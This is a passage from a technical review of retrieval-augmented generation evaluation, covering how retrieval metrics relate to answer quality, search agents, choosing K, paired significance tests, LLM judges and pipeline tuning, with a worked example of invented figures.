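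*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus using the same retriever. Across the agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with recall by the 25th search. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120B, made 33. Six agents is a small sample, but a comparison within questions supports the same conclusion. On 366 questions, only some of the agents found a document that contained the answer. Those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. The models' own knowledge therefore contributed little, unlike in many of the question sets used in earlier correlation studies.

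Continued searching did not help much either. Between 78 and 94% of searches returned no new evidence, and agents rarely found later what they had missed early. Liu and colleagues attribute the missing evidence to poor queries rather than a poor retriever, because average recall of the answer documents ranged from 52.0 to 78.7% with the same retriever. That range shows that queries matter, but a study with only one retriever cannot measure how much a better one would have helped.

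High run recall is also no guarantee of a correct answer. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built an agent whose BM25 tool retrieves up to 1,000 documents per search but shows only five excerpts unless the agent asks for more. They counted recall at several stages:

| Model | Retrieved (%) | Excerpt shown (%) | Opened or cited (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
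| GPT-5.5 | 94.7 | 73.6 | 58.9 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 58.2 | 40.9 | 54.8 |

The two models' searches retrieved almost the same share of the evidence, but the models' accuracy differed by 28 points. Run recall should therefore count only text that the model receives. Better retrieval still helped within this one agent design. Tuning BM25 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on 100 questions, although the team had chosen the settings using questions from the same benchmark.

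The clearest case of an agent compensating for poor search comes from programming. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a coding agent had to find and edit the right files. Its score varied by only about 0.04 across exact text search, a keyword index and a dense index. On a smaller set of tasks, changing the language model changed the score by 0.03 to 0.30. Code is full of distinctive names, which probably makes it easy for an agent to recover from a bad search.

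*Agentic-R* (2026) reports that a retriever trained specifically for agents beat the next best retriever by a modest two to three points with three different agents.

### Long answers and reports

Agents compensate more successfully when the output is a long answer, though the evidence is more limited. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, tested ten retrievers with the same agent on 175 StackExchange questions. Experts had divided each question into the aspects a good answer should cover. GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 against a reference. The table shows six of the retrievers, with GPT-5-mini as the agent.

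| Retriever | α-nDCG@25 on the original question | Quality after 1 round | Quality after 3 rounds | Quality when the agent decides when to stop | Rounds it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 3.95 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 5.1 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | 63.7 | 3.77 | 4.16 | 4.43 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 49.5 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 4.49 | 6.3 |
| GTE-7B | 45.5 | 3.84 | 4.23 | 4.51 | 6.7 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 41.0 | 3.65 | 4.11 | 4.42 | 7.2 |
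| BM25 | 40.3 | 3.67 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 5.7 |

Across all ten retrievers, the published figures give a correlation of 0.64 between α-nDCG on the original question and answer quality after one round of searching, and 0.72 after three. When GPT-5-mini could decide when to stop, α-nDCG had a correlation of zero with answer quality and −0.75 with the number of rounds. For another agent, Qwen3.5-122B, these correlations were 0.44 and −0.50. A weak retriever therefore mostly led to more searches rather than worse answers.

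BM25 was again an exception, needing fewer rounds than expected from its low score. Ten retrievers are too few to estimate correlations precisely. The grades also clustered near 4.4, so they may not reflect real differences between answers.

Hu and colleagues' second set of questions asked for background references on a research topic. The score was the share of relevant papers that the agent mentioned or cited, with extra weight for the most relevant. BM25's large lead in short-answer accuracy did not carry over to these questions, where gte-Qwen scored 33.0%, BM25 30.7% and ReasonIR 26.2%. However, the score does not measure how well the agent wrote about the papers it found.

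*DRBench Pro* (2026) comes closer to report quality by measuring how much knowledge an agent retrieves and how much of it reaches the final report. Of seven language models tested on 24 tasks, Qwen3.8 Max kept the largest share of the knowledge it retrieved, 65.6%. Even this model left out more than a third of what it found, so an increase in run recall would lead to a smaller gain in the report.

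## How to evaluate and tune retrieval for generation

Retrieval scores are easier to compute and good at exposing weak settings, so a team can use them to screen many settings. It can then use end-task scores, which take more work but measure the text that readers receive, to compare the few that remain. The seven steps below follow that order, using the invented example of a manufacturer whose system writes short fault reports from 40,000 notes by engineers. Its test set has 200 queries, each with a list of nuggets and a record of the notes that contain them. Its end-task score is nugget coverage.

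### 1. Check that the test set can rank retrievers

The team should start by running the generator with no documents, with the ground-truth documents and with the current retriever's results. In the invented example, the scores are:

| Documents given to the generator | Nugget coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| Top 10 from the current retriever | 0.52 |
| Ground-truth documents | 0.70 |

The reports depend heavily on the documents, and a better retriever could raise the score by as much as about 0.18. If all three scores were close, changing the retriever could not affect the result much, and the test set would be no use for ranking retrievers. Close scores may mean that the generator is able to answer without the documents, that it makes little use of them, or that the scoring method misses differences between the reports.

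If the score is low without documents but nearly the same with retrieved documents as with ground-truth documents, the retriever is already good enough for this generator, and the team should work on the prompt or the model instead. The ground-truth score is only a rough upper limit, because the labels may leave out useful documents.

Scoring a text that is certainly wrong, such as the reference summary for a different query, also helps show whether a dataset is a weak test. In *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, such a text scored 5.0 ROUGE points below the best summariser on Cochrane, compared with 18.3 on Multi-News, so Cochrane was a weak test.

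### 2. Discard weak settings with retrieval metrics

The labels should match what the output needs. For a question that one good document can answer, hit rate is enough, and *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) recommends recall for tasks that need comprehensive coverage. For reports, the closest match is subtopic recall with nugget labels. For questions that need several passages, *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) uses "perfect recall", which gives credit only if every required passage is present. Across the retrieval settings in its development set, perfect recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with answer accuracy, compared with 0.69 for ordinary recall. Teams can also use labels from the generator itself, such as those behind eRAG and UDCG, but they have to remake them for each generator.

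Labels should also be as fine-grained as the text the generator receives. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* compares two ways of measuring recall on the same system. When a reference passage counted as found if the system returned any passage from the same document, recall had a correlation of 0.05 with human ratings of the answers. When recall was the share of the reference passage's words that the system returned, the correlation was 0.35.

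At this stage the team should drop only settings that are clearly worse, because two reasonable metrics can rank different settings first. In *RAGCompass* (2026), which compares five retrievers, the graph-based HippoRAG2 had the highest recall at 5 and the learned keyword retriever SPLADE-v3 had the highest nDCG at 5. A team that kept only the top retriever on one metric would have discarded the other without testing its answers. Keeping three to five settings is usually practical.

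### 3. Run the finalists end to end

The team should then generate outputs with each remaining setting, keeping the model version, prompt, temperature, document order and length limit the same. Otherwise a change in the score may not come from the retriever. The length limit matters especially for nugget coverage, since a longer report has room for more nuggets.

The team also needs a trustworthy end-task score, and language models now do most of the scoring. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* tests metrics from four software libraries on 96 questions about a French company's telecommunications documents. A single system, which gave GPT-3.5 the top five passages, answered all the questions. Two employees rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85. Metrics from the RAGChecker toolkit matched the ratings best, especially its measure of how much of the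 reference answer a response contains. Faithfulness metrics, which compare the answer with the retrieved text instead of the reference answer, matched the ratings poorly. METEOR, an older word-matching score, did surprisingly well.

With only one system, however, a good correlation does not prove that a metric can compare systems. The study's example is a metric that measures only how easy a question is. It would correlate with human ratings, because people tend to rate answers to easy questions higher, but it would give every system the same score. The study therefore recommends testing metrics on at least two systems. The study's single-system design can still rule out metrics, because a metric that disagrees with people even on one system is not measuring what they care about.

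*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking people to compare two systems' answers to the same question. On 280 pairs, the toolkit's scores correlated at 0.62 with the annotators' overall preferences, and the annotators' preferences correlated at 0.70 with each other. The manufacturer could similarly have two engineers compare 50 pairs of reports without knowing which setting produced them, then check how often the language model prefers the same report.

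The choice of judge can decide the result. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) replaced retrieved passages that a language model had judged not to support an answer, then scored the generated answers on 18 requests from the 2025 TREC RAG track. Human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep passages with useful evidence. With Qwen3 as the judge, the share of vital nuggets in the answers was 0.029 higher than in a control that replaced similar passages at random. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the same answers were no better than the control (a difference of −0.0003). The two judges agreed on the direction of the change for only 8 of the 18 requests. A team should choose its judge before seeing any results, and score the finalists with a second judge if the gap between them is small.

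### 4. Sweep K on the end-task score

Recall alone cannot choose K, so the team has to test several values on the finished text. The average number of relevant documents, which Giorgi and colleagues recommended, is a reasonable place to start. The manufacturer tests four settings:

| Setting (invented figures) | R@K | Nugget coverage | Input cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: BM25, K = 10 | 0.58 | 0.52 | $6.25 |
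| B: dense with reranker, K = 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 | $6.25 |
| C: dense with reranker, K = 20 | 0.79 | 0.60 | $12.50 |
| D: dense with reranker, K = 50 | 0.91 | 0.55 | $31.25 |

The costs are based on 500 tokens per note at the price Dallaire used for GPT-5 and exclude the reranker and the output. Setting D has by far the best recall, but its reports contain fewer nuggets than those from B or C, and it costs five times as much as B.

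*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) shows why a curve like this can rise and then fall. In its system, a retriever finds K software tools that might suit a request and a language model picks one. The final accuracy is recall at K multiplied by the model's accuracy when the right tool is on the list. On 3,616 requests, the results were:

| K | Recall (%) | Accuracy when the right tool is present (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
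|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| 15 | 98.2 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| 50 | 98.8 | 81.0 | 80.0 |

Recall had almost stopped rising by K = 15, while the extra candidates kept making the choice harder. The curve is also nearly flat at the top, and when several values of K score about the same, it makes sense to use the smallest. Summaries have no such simple formula, because a missing document usually removes part of the text instead of making all of it wrong.

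A team can also let K vary by query. TAA-k, the method in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026), aims to cut each ranked list where the retriever's similarity scores begin to look like noise. It finds the sharpest bend in the curve of scores, tests cut-offs near it, and chooses the one after which the remaining scores best fit a standard statistical model of a distribution's tail. The paper compares TAA-k with three other ways of choosing K for each query, using GPT-4o to answer questions from three datasets. Each cell gives precision, recall and answer accuracy, all in %.

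| Method | WebQuestions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-k | 54.7 / 76.3 / 78.2 | 44.2 / 64.5 / 47.5 | 48.4 / 71.3 / 47.6 |
| Self-Route | 58.4 / 22.1 / 76.9 | 49.3 / 82.3 / 55.6 | 50.1 / 85.0 / 48.6 |
| Surprise | 52.9 / 65.4 / 79.7 | 50.8 / 63.3 / 56.7 | 52.9 / 66.9 / 41.9 |
| TAA-k | 50.6 / 94.4 / 79.7 | 50.6 / 94.3 / 58.6 | 51.0 / 95.1 / 46.7 |

TAA-k had the highest average accuracy (61.6%, against 60.4% for Self-Route), although its precision was the lowest of the four on WebQuestions and slightly below Surprise's on the other two datasets. Song and colleagues explain that passages without the exact answer, which their labels mark as irrelevant, can still contain partial facts or help identify the right person or place.

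The gain is small and uneven. On MuSiQue, TAA-k was less accurate than two of the other methods despite much higher recall. On WebQuestions, Self-Route found only 22% of the relevant passages and lost less than three points of accuracy, so recall hardly mattered there. The accuracy results don't include a fixed K, so they do not show that an adaptive K beats a well-chosen constant one. A team should include its best fixed K in any test of an adaptive one.

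### 5. Compare settings query by query

Some queries are hard for every setting, and this variation between queries hides small differences between settings if the team compares only their average scores. Subtracting one setting's score from the other's on each query removes most of this variation. If two settings' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across queries, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the difference, and so halves the number of queries needed to detect a given difference.

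Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of queries. With one output per query from each setting, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ δ²

SD is the standard deviation of the per-query differences, and δ is the smallest average difference the team wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The team can estimate SD from a small trial run.

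| Difference to detect | Queries needed if SD = 0.15 | Queries needed if SD = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 197 | 546 |
| 0.02 | 442 | 1,227 |
| 0.01 | 1,766 | 4,906 |

About 200 queries are therefore enough to detect a difference of 0.03 if the SD is 0.15. With the same SD, an evaluation on the 19 requests in the NeuCLIR collection could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. In the earlier calculation, choosing the best of 15 retrieval stacks instead of the average one gained 0.04, which is too small to detect reliably with 19 requests.

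If the manufacturer's differences have an SD of 0.15 for every pair of settings, 200 queries give a 95% interval of about ±0.02 around each difference. B beats A by 0.04 to 0.08, and C beats D by 0.03 to 0.07, but C's advantage over B could be anywhere from about zero to 0.04. The manufacturer can choose B and save half the input cost, or collect about 440 queries to find out whether C is really better by 0.02.

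The formula assumes that the queries are independent. If the engineers wrote five queries about each fault, the five would tend to succeed or fail together, and 200 queries would carry less information than 200 independent ones. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

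Generators also produce a different text on each run. Repeating each query averages out some of this noise, but new queries are usually a better use of the budget. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, spent about 34 million tokens in three different ways to compare two search strategies for an agent:

| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per run | Standard error (points of F1) |
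|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Setting the generator's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always chooses the most likely next word, does not remove the need for more questions. In the same study, this setting cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but left the comparison about as precise as before.

When each answer is scored right or wrong, only the queries that one setting gets right and the other gets wrong help show which setting is better. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact paired test needs at least six such queries, all favouring the same setting, to reach significance at the 5% level. If the settings were equally good, the chance of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, and for five it would be 0.063. With 60 queries, an improvement must therefore be at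 least ten percentage points to be significant.

For graded scores, one option is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-query differences by size and compares the gains with the losses. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it to compare two legal search systems on 117 queries and corrects for testing several metrics at once. Without a correction, a team that runs many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by chance. The test can favour a setting that helps most queries slightly but badly hurts a few, so the team should also look at the average difference and the worst losses.

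### 6. Measure how much the retrieval score can be trusted

By this point the team has both kinds of score for the finalists and can check how well one predicts the other on its own data. In the invented example, recall ranks four of the six pairs of settings in the same order as coverage, but D has the highest recall and C has the highest coverage. Choosing D based on recall would therefore give 0.05 less coverage than choosing C. This loss is the selection regret, and it matters more to the team than a correlation because it measures how much worse the chosen setting is than the best one.

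The check should treat the choice of retriever and the choice of K separately. At K = 10, recall correctly ranks the dense retriever with a reranker above BM25, so the manufacturer can keep using it to screen retrievers. But recall can't be used to choose between K = 20 and K = 50, because it never falls as K increases, even if the reports get worse.

Four settings and one set of queries give only one comparison of the two winners. To estimate how often they match, the team can draw 200 queries at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute both winners, and repeat the process a thousand times. To estimate the regret fairly, it should choose the setting on some of the queries and measure the loss on the others. Otherwise, chance will make the best-scoring setting look better than it is.

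Ghosh and colleagues ran the second check on 11 retrieval systems from the 2025 TREC track. They compared the track's usual relevance labels with stricter ones, which credited a relevant passage only if a language model judged that it helped to answer the request. With each type of label, they picked the system with the best nDCG on some of the 18 requests and scored its answers on the rest. The stricter labels brought the ranking of systems closer to the ranking by answer quality, raising Kendall's τ from 0.24 to 0.35 with one judge and to 0.42 with the other. But under the main prompt, using the stricter labels to choose a system did not improve the answers on the held-out requests. The change was −0.007 with Qwen3 as the judge and +0.002 with Claude Sonnet 5.

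The retrieval scores were even less useful for predicting answer quality. Ghosh and colleagues fitted 60 linear models that predicted quality from nDCG and tested each one on requests not used to fit it. Every model did worse than predicting the average quality each time. With 18 requests, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but a team would need a fairly strong one to rely on retrieval scores alone.

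### 7. Repeat the test when the generator changes

The best retrieval setting can change with a new model, which may answer more questions without retrieval, ignore distractors better or handle a larger K. Even a new prompt can change which setting is best. Ghosh and colleagues repeated their selection test with a prompt that also asked the model to cover more distinct facts and report disagreements between passages. The retrievers, labels and model stayed the same, but choosing with the stricter labels now improved the held-out answers by 0.058 as scored by Qwen3 and by 0.032 as scored by Claude Sonnet 5.

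The team rarely needs to repeat the whole process. It can rerun the three baselines from the first step and the sweep of K for the two or three best settings, and return to the discarded settings only if the ranking of the best ones changes.

### Finding which half is at fault

A poor end-task score does not show what caused it. RAGChecker breaks the reference answer and the generated text into single claims, then has a language model check which claims the retrieved passages support. Suppose the reference answer has ten claims and the passages support eight of them. The generated report contains nine claims: five of those eight, three wrong claims taken from the passages, and one wrong claim that is not in the passages.

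| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | reference claims that the passages support ÷ all reference claims | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Context utilisation | supported reference claims that the report contains ÷ all supported reference claims | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Noise sensitivity | wrong claims that the passages support ÷ all claims in the report | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Hallucination | wrong claims that no passage supports ÷ all claims in the report | 1/9 = 0.11 |

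Low claim recall suggests a problem with the retriever, and a better retriever or a larger K may help. If claim recall is high but context utilisation is low, the generator is leaving out information it received, so the team can try a different prompt, a stronger model or fewer documents. High noise sensitivity means the generator repeats wrong or misleading statements from its input, so the team can filter the documents more strictly or use a model that judges them better. In the manufacturer's case, increasing K from 20 to 50 raised recall but lowered coverage, so context utilisation must have fallen.

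Ru and colleagues tested two retrievers with four generators on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest generators, all as percentages. F1 combines the precision and recall of the claims in the answer.

| Generator and retriever | Claim recall | Context utilisation | Noise sensitivity | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BM25 | 74.0 | 61.4 | 30.3 | 50.3 |
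| GPT-4, E5-Mistral (dense) | 83.5 | 60.4 | 32.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, BM25 | 74.0 | 54.9 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, E5-Mistral (dense) | 83.5 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

The better retriever raised F1 by two to three points, and the better generator raised it by about eight. Context utilisation hardly depended on the retriever. Each generator used about the same share of the information it received, so some of the extra information reached the answer. But the extra passages also brought in more misleading statements, and noise sensitivity rose.

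Increasing K from 5 to 20 had a similar effect, raising claim recall from 61.5 to 77.6% but F1 only from 51.7 to 53.4%. A prompt that asked the generator to use the passages fully and avoid noise raised context utilisation from 59.2 to 63.7%, but it also raised noise sensitivity from 35.4 to 38.1%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle this trade-off better.

### What software can automate

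*AutoRAG* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool that automatically tests the options for one stage of a pipeline, keeps the best and passes its output to the next stage. The experiment included 4 ways to rewrite the query, 7 retrieval methods, 2 ways of adding neighbouring passages, 9 reranking options and 2 prompt layouts. Testing every combination would take 1,008 trials, and going stage by stage took 24.

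Tuning one stage at a time saves work but assumes that the best option at each stage is also the best in the finished pipeline. AutoRAG chose every stage up to the reranker on a retrieval score and evaluated the generated answers only when comparing prompts. The score was a version of average precision, based on GPT-4 Turbo's relevance labels, that divides by the number of relevant passages found rather than the number in the collection. A list with one relevant passage at the top and nine irrelevant ones below it scores a perfect 1. This may suit questions with short answers, but teams that write reports should use a coverage metric instead.

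The results still show why testing on one's own data is worthwhile. On 107 questions about AI research papers, three of the eight rerankers gave worse lists than no reranker. Small gaps between scores can also be unreliable. The two prompt layouts had ROUGE scores of 0.3093 and 0.3055, but when the team reran the better layout with the same model at temperature zero, it scored 0.3054. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much AutoRAG improves a pipeline compared with other methods.

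Newer tools search more widely. *RAISE* (2026) compares automatic optimisers on complete pipelines under fixed budgets. Its options for the query prompt, chunking, retriever and reranker give 34,560 combinations, some of them redundant. *IRAH* (2026) uses a tree search that first explores the main design choices and then tunes the numerical settings. These tools can carry out the sweeps in steps 2 to 4, but the team still has to choose which score to maximise. It should also test the winning configuration on queries that the search did not use.

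### Predicting weak answers after launch

Systems in use have no reference answers or relevance labels for new queries, so Tian and colleagues tested whether easily computed signals could replace them. Each signal predicted little by itself, so they combined several in a linear regression trained on 8,757 questions. The best combinations of signals available before the model wrote an answer, which covered retrieval, text readability and the model's uncertainty about the documents, had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 to 0.33 with answer quality. Adding the model's confidence in its finished answer raised this to 0.37 to 0.40. The gain from retrieval was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.24 before the answer and 0.25 to 0.26 after it.

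These forecasts are too weak to justify accepting or rejecting a single answer, but they could help a team decide which outputs to send to a human reviewer, since a sample of low-scoring outputs should contain more errors than a random sample. As the number of documents rose from 2 to 10, the signals available before generation became less accurate and the model's confidence became more informative. Tian and colleagues tested only short answers from one 8-billion-parameter model, so a team that generates reports would need to check whether the same signals work for long text.

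### When retrieval metrics are enough

A team can sometimes skip the end-to-end comparison. This is safest when the gap between retrievers is large, each query triggers a single search, and the labels match the output. In Ru and colleagues' tests, the retriever whose claim recall was 9.5 points higher gave a better F1 with all four generators. If two retrievers differ by that much at the same K, running the generator will probably confirm the choice, and a check on 50 queries is enough to catch an exception. This reasoning does not apply to agents that write their own queries.

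Retrieval metrics also matter more when the output must cite every relevant document, as in a list of trials for a medical review or of contracts for a court case. Each document the retriever misses is then an error in the final result. In the medical review test by Xie and colleagues, better recall helped the models list more of the right studies, but GPT-5.4 still left out about half of the relevant ones it received. A team with this kind of task can choose its retriever on recall alone, but it should have the generator assess the documents one at a time or in small batches, and it should count how many relevant ones reach the final list.
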